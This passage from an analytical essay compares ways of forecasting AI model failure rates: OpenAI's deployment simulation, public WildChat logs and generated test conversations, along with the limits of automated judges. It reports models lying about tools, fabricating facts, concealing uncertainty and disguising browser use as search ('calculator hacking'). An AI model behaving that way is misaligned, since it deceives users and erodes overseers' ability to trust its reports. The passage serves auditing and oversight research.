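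The simulation did less well against the simplest forecast, that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. It was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but that comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in categories that changed, and nobody knows beforehand which categories will change.

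### The 21-fold miss

The table compares the two forecasts for five of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Simulation's error | Error if no change assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× | 3.2× |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
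| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would almost disappear, but it became three times as common. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size currently limit how far anyone can rely on the method.

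The team made the final GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before any member had looked at the results. They later corrected two mistakes, both of which had made the simulation look better than it was.

To find where the errors came from, they ran GPT-5.4 on two sets of contexts, one from GPT-5.2's traffic and one from its own. For example, a failure might occur 30 times per 100,000 replies in real use, but only 10 times in simulation with contexts from GPT-5.4's own traffic and 8 times with contexts from GPT-5.2's. With its own contexts, the model and the conversations match real use, so the threefold error must come from the simulated environment. The older contexts contribute a further factor of 10/8, or 1.25, for a total error of 3 × 1.25 = 3.75. The two errors can also go in opposite directions and partly cancel.

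The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main reason was that the simulation produced replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since fixed. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5×. This is encouraging for a sampling frame because it means contexts from the previous model's users were a fairly good substitute for those of the new model's users.

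Agents are harder to simulate, because a candidate model can't safely edit real files or send real emails during a test. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. They then used a model to identify the real record in each pair of real and simulated ones. It wrongly chose the simulated record 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, once the model simulating the tools had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

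### WildChat in place of ChatGPT traffic

Williams and colleagues then replaced the ChatGPT contexts with 100,000 random WildChat conversations and had the same three models rewrite the final reply in each. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT contexts. The WildChat conversations were two to three years old by then, and two-thirds of those in the sample had at most two user messages.

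*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The rates in public chats had a correlation of 0.65 with the rates in actual use. This is a lenient test because the rates span four orders of magnitude, so any source will do fairly well if it shows models fabricating facts more often than they produce extremist propaganda.

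Ranking the models within one category is harder. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.57. In the smaller test, using WildChat to pick the better of two models gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Individual forecasts could be far off. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the true rate, a factor of about 11 either way.

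For misalignment categories, such as lying about tools or concealing uncertainty, the average error was 3.6×. These graders could read the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see, and without it the average error rose to 4.0×. An outsider would also have to use the public API, whereas Sheahan and Carroll ran the models with OpenAI's full set of safeguards.

The forecasts were worst for six misalignment categories related to agents and tools, where Sheahan and Carroll put the errors at about 37 times those in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with the average of 3.6×, because these are six of the eight misalignment categories. Perhaps they averaged the 3.6 on a logarithmic scale, which gives a few very large errors less influence, but they don't explain the difference. I would not use WildChat to estimate any failure that depends on tools.

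### How an unrepresentative log can still predict failure rates

The model under test generates the replies in these tests, so the log only has to supply suitable contexts. If conversations of type *i* make up a share *pᵢ* of real use and *qᵢ* of the log, and the model fails on a fraction *rᵢ* of them, the true failure rate is the sum of *pᵢrᵢ* and the estimate is the sum of *qᵢrᵢ*. If every *qᵢ* is within a factor of *k* of *pᵢ*, the estimate is within a factor of *k* of the true rate.

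The actual error is usually much smaller than *k*. Suppose a model fails in 1% of programming conversations and 0.2% of others. If programming makes up 5% of use, the true failure rate is 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 0.2% = 0.24%. If programming makes up 14.5% of the log, the log gives an estimate of 0.32%. That estimate is only about a third too high, even though programming's share of the log is almost three times its share of use.

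The limit disappears when the log has almost no conversations of some type. If a failure occurs only in agentic tasks, and these make up 5% of use but 0.1% of the log, the estimate will be 50 times too low. The reasoning also depends on the model failing equally often on conversations of the same type from both sources. WildChat's users knew that others would read what they wrote, so their conversations about health, for example, may be less revealing than private ones.

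Hicke and Tomlinson's results are therefore compatible with OpenAI's. An auditor can't use WildChat to find out what share of users write fiction or ask about travel. Nor can they use it to calculate a per-account rate, because IP addresses don't match accounts one to one. They can still use it to estimate a rough rate for failures that occur in many kinds of ordinary chat.

### Which decisions can tolerate the error

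A forecast that may be wrong by a factor of 11 is good enough when it is far from the threshold for action. Suppose a regulator wants to investigate any failure that occurs more than 10 times in 100,000 replies. If the WildChat forecast is 200 per 100,000, the true rate is probably at least 18, so she can investigate. If the forecast is 15, the true rate could be from about 1 to 165, and she needs the provider's records. An auditor could also use such forecasts to decide which failures to look for first, or which to ask a provider about.

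Public logs are not good enough to certify that a model meets a limit or to choose between two similar versions of it. An auditor who used them to pick the safer of two models would be wrong more than a third of the time. They also can't rule out rare disasters. OpenAI doesn't expect its own simulation to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing it.

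The accuracy of the 60 past forecasts is weaker evidence than 60 independent tests would provide, because the forecasts are clustered in only three releases, and those for the same release share the same software, users and period. The error could be larger for another company's model, since all the models came from one company and WildChat's users were talking to that company's earlier models. The error could also grow as WildChat ages, or after a new model gains tools that change what people ask it to do.

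The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of 1.2× when OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own traffic. This figure measures only the error from the simulated environment, since the contexts were already the right ones. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation since making them.

OpenAI compared a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a simulation of another model, rather than with real use. If the simulations find only half of each model's failures, the ratio between the models' failure rates will still be right, but it will be misleading if they miss a larger share of one model's failures than the other's. From this comparison, OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar comparison on more than 54,000 internal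 coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's staff set these tasks, and their work may differ from that of its customers.

### Rates from constructed tests

Many audits use neither a provider's records nor a public log. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft tool that generates test conversations from a written specification. In their example, the researchers generated five scenarios for each combination of six kinds of deception and four situations, such as a user who starts from a false premise. GPT-5.5 talked with another model playing the user and behaved acceptably in 82% of the 120 conversations.

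Fogliato and colleagues warn that this rate applies only to conversations that the test design would produce. Generating more conversations would narrow the margin of error, about seven percentage points here, but the estimate would still describe generated conversations. A claim about real traffic also needs evidence, from sampling or another source, that links generated conversations to real ones. Deployment simulation provides this link by drawing its contexts at random from real use. For WildChat, the evidence is the measured error on past models.

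The judge, the model that grades the conversations, needs to be checked separately. When Fogliato and colleagues changed the judge, the rate for the same 120 transcripts ranged from 80% to 95%. GPT-5.5 scored 82% with itself as judge and 80% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 as judge. Opus scored 64% with GPT-5.5 as judge and 97% with itself as judge.

Deployment simulation can't reveal this kind of error, because the same software grades the simulated replies and the real ones. If the software misses half of all fabricated facts in both, the forecast will match the measured rate, but both will be half the true rate. An auditor would need people to check a random sample of the grades, including those for replies that the software passed.
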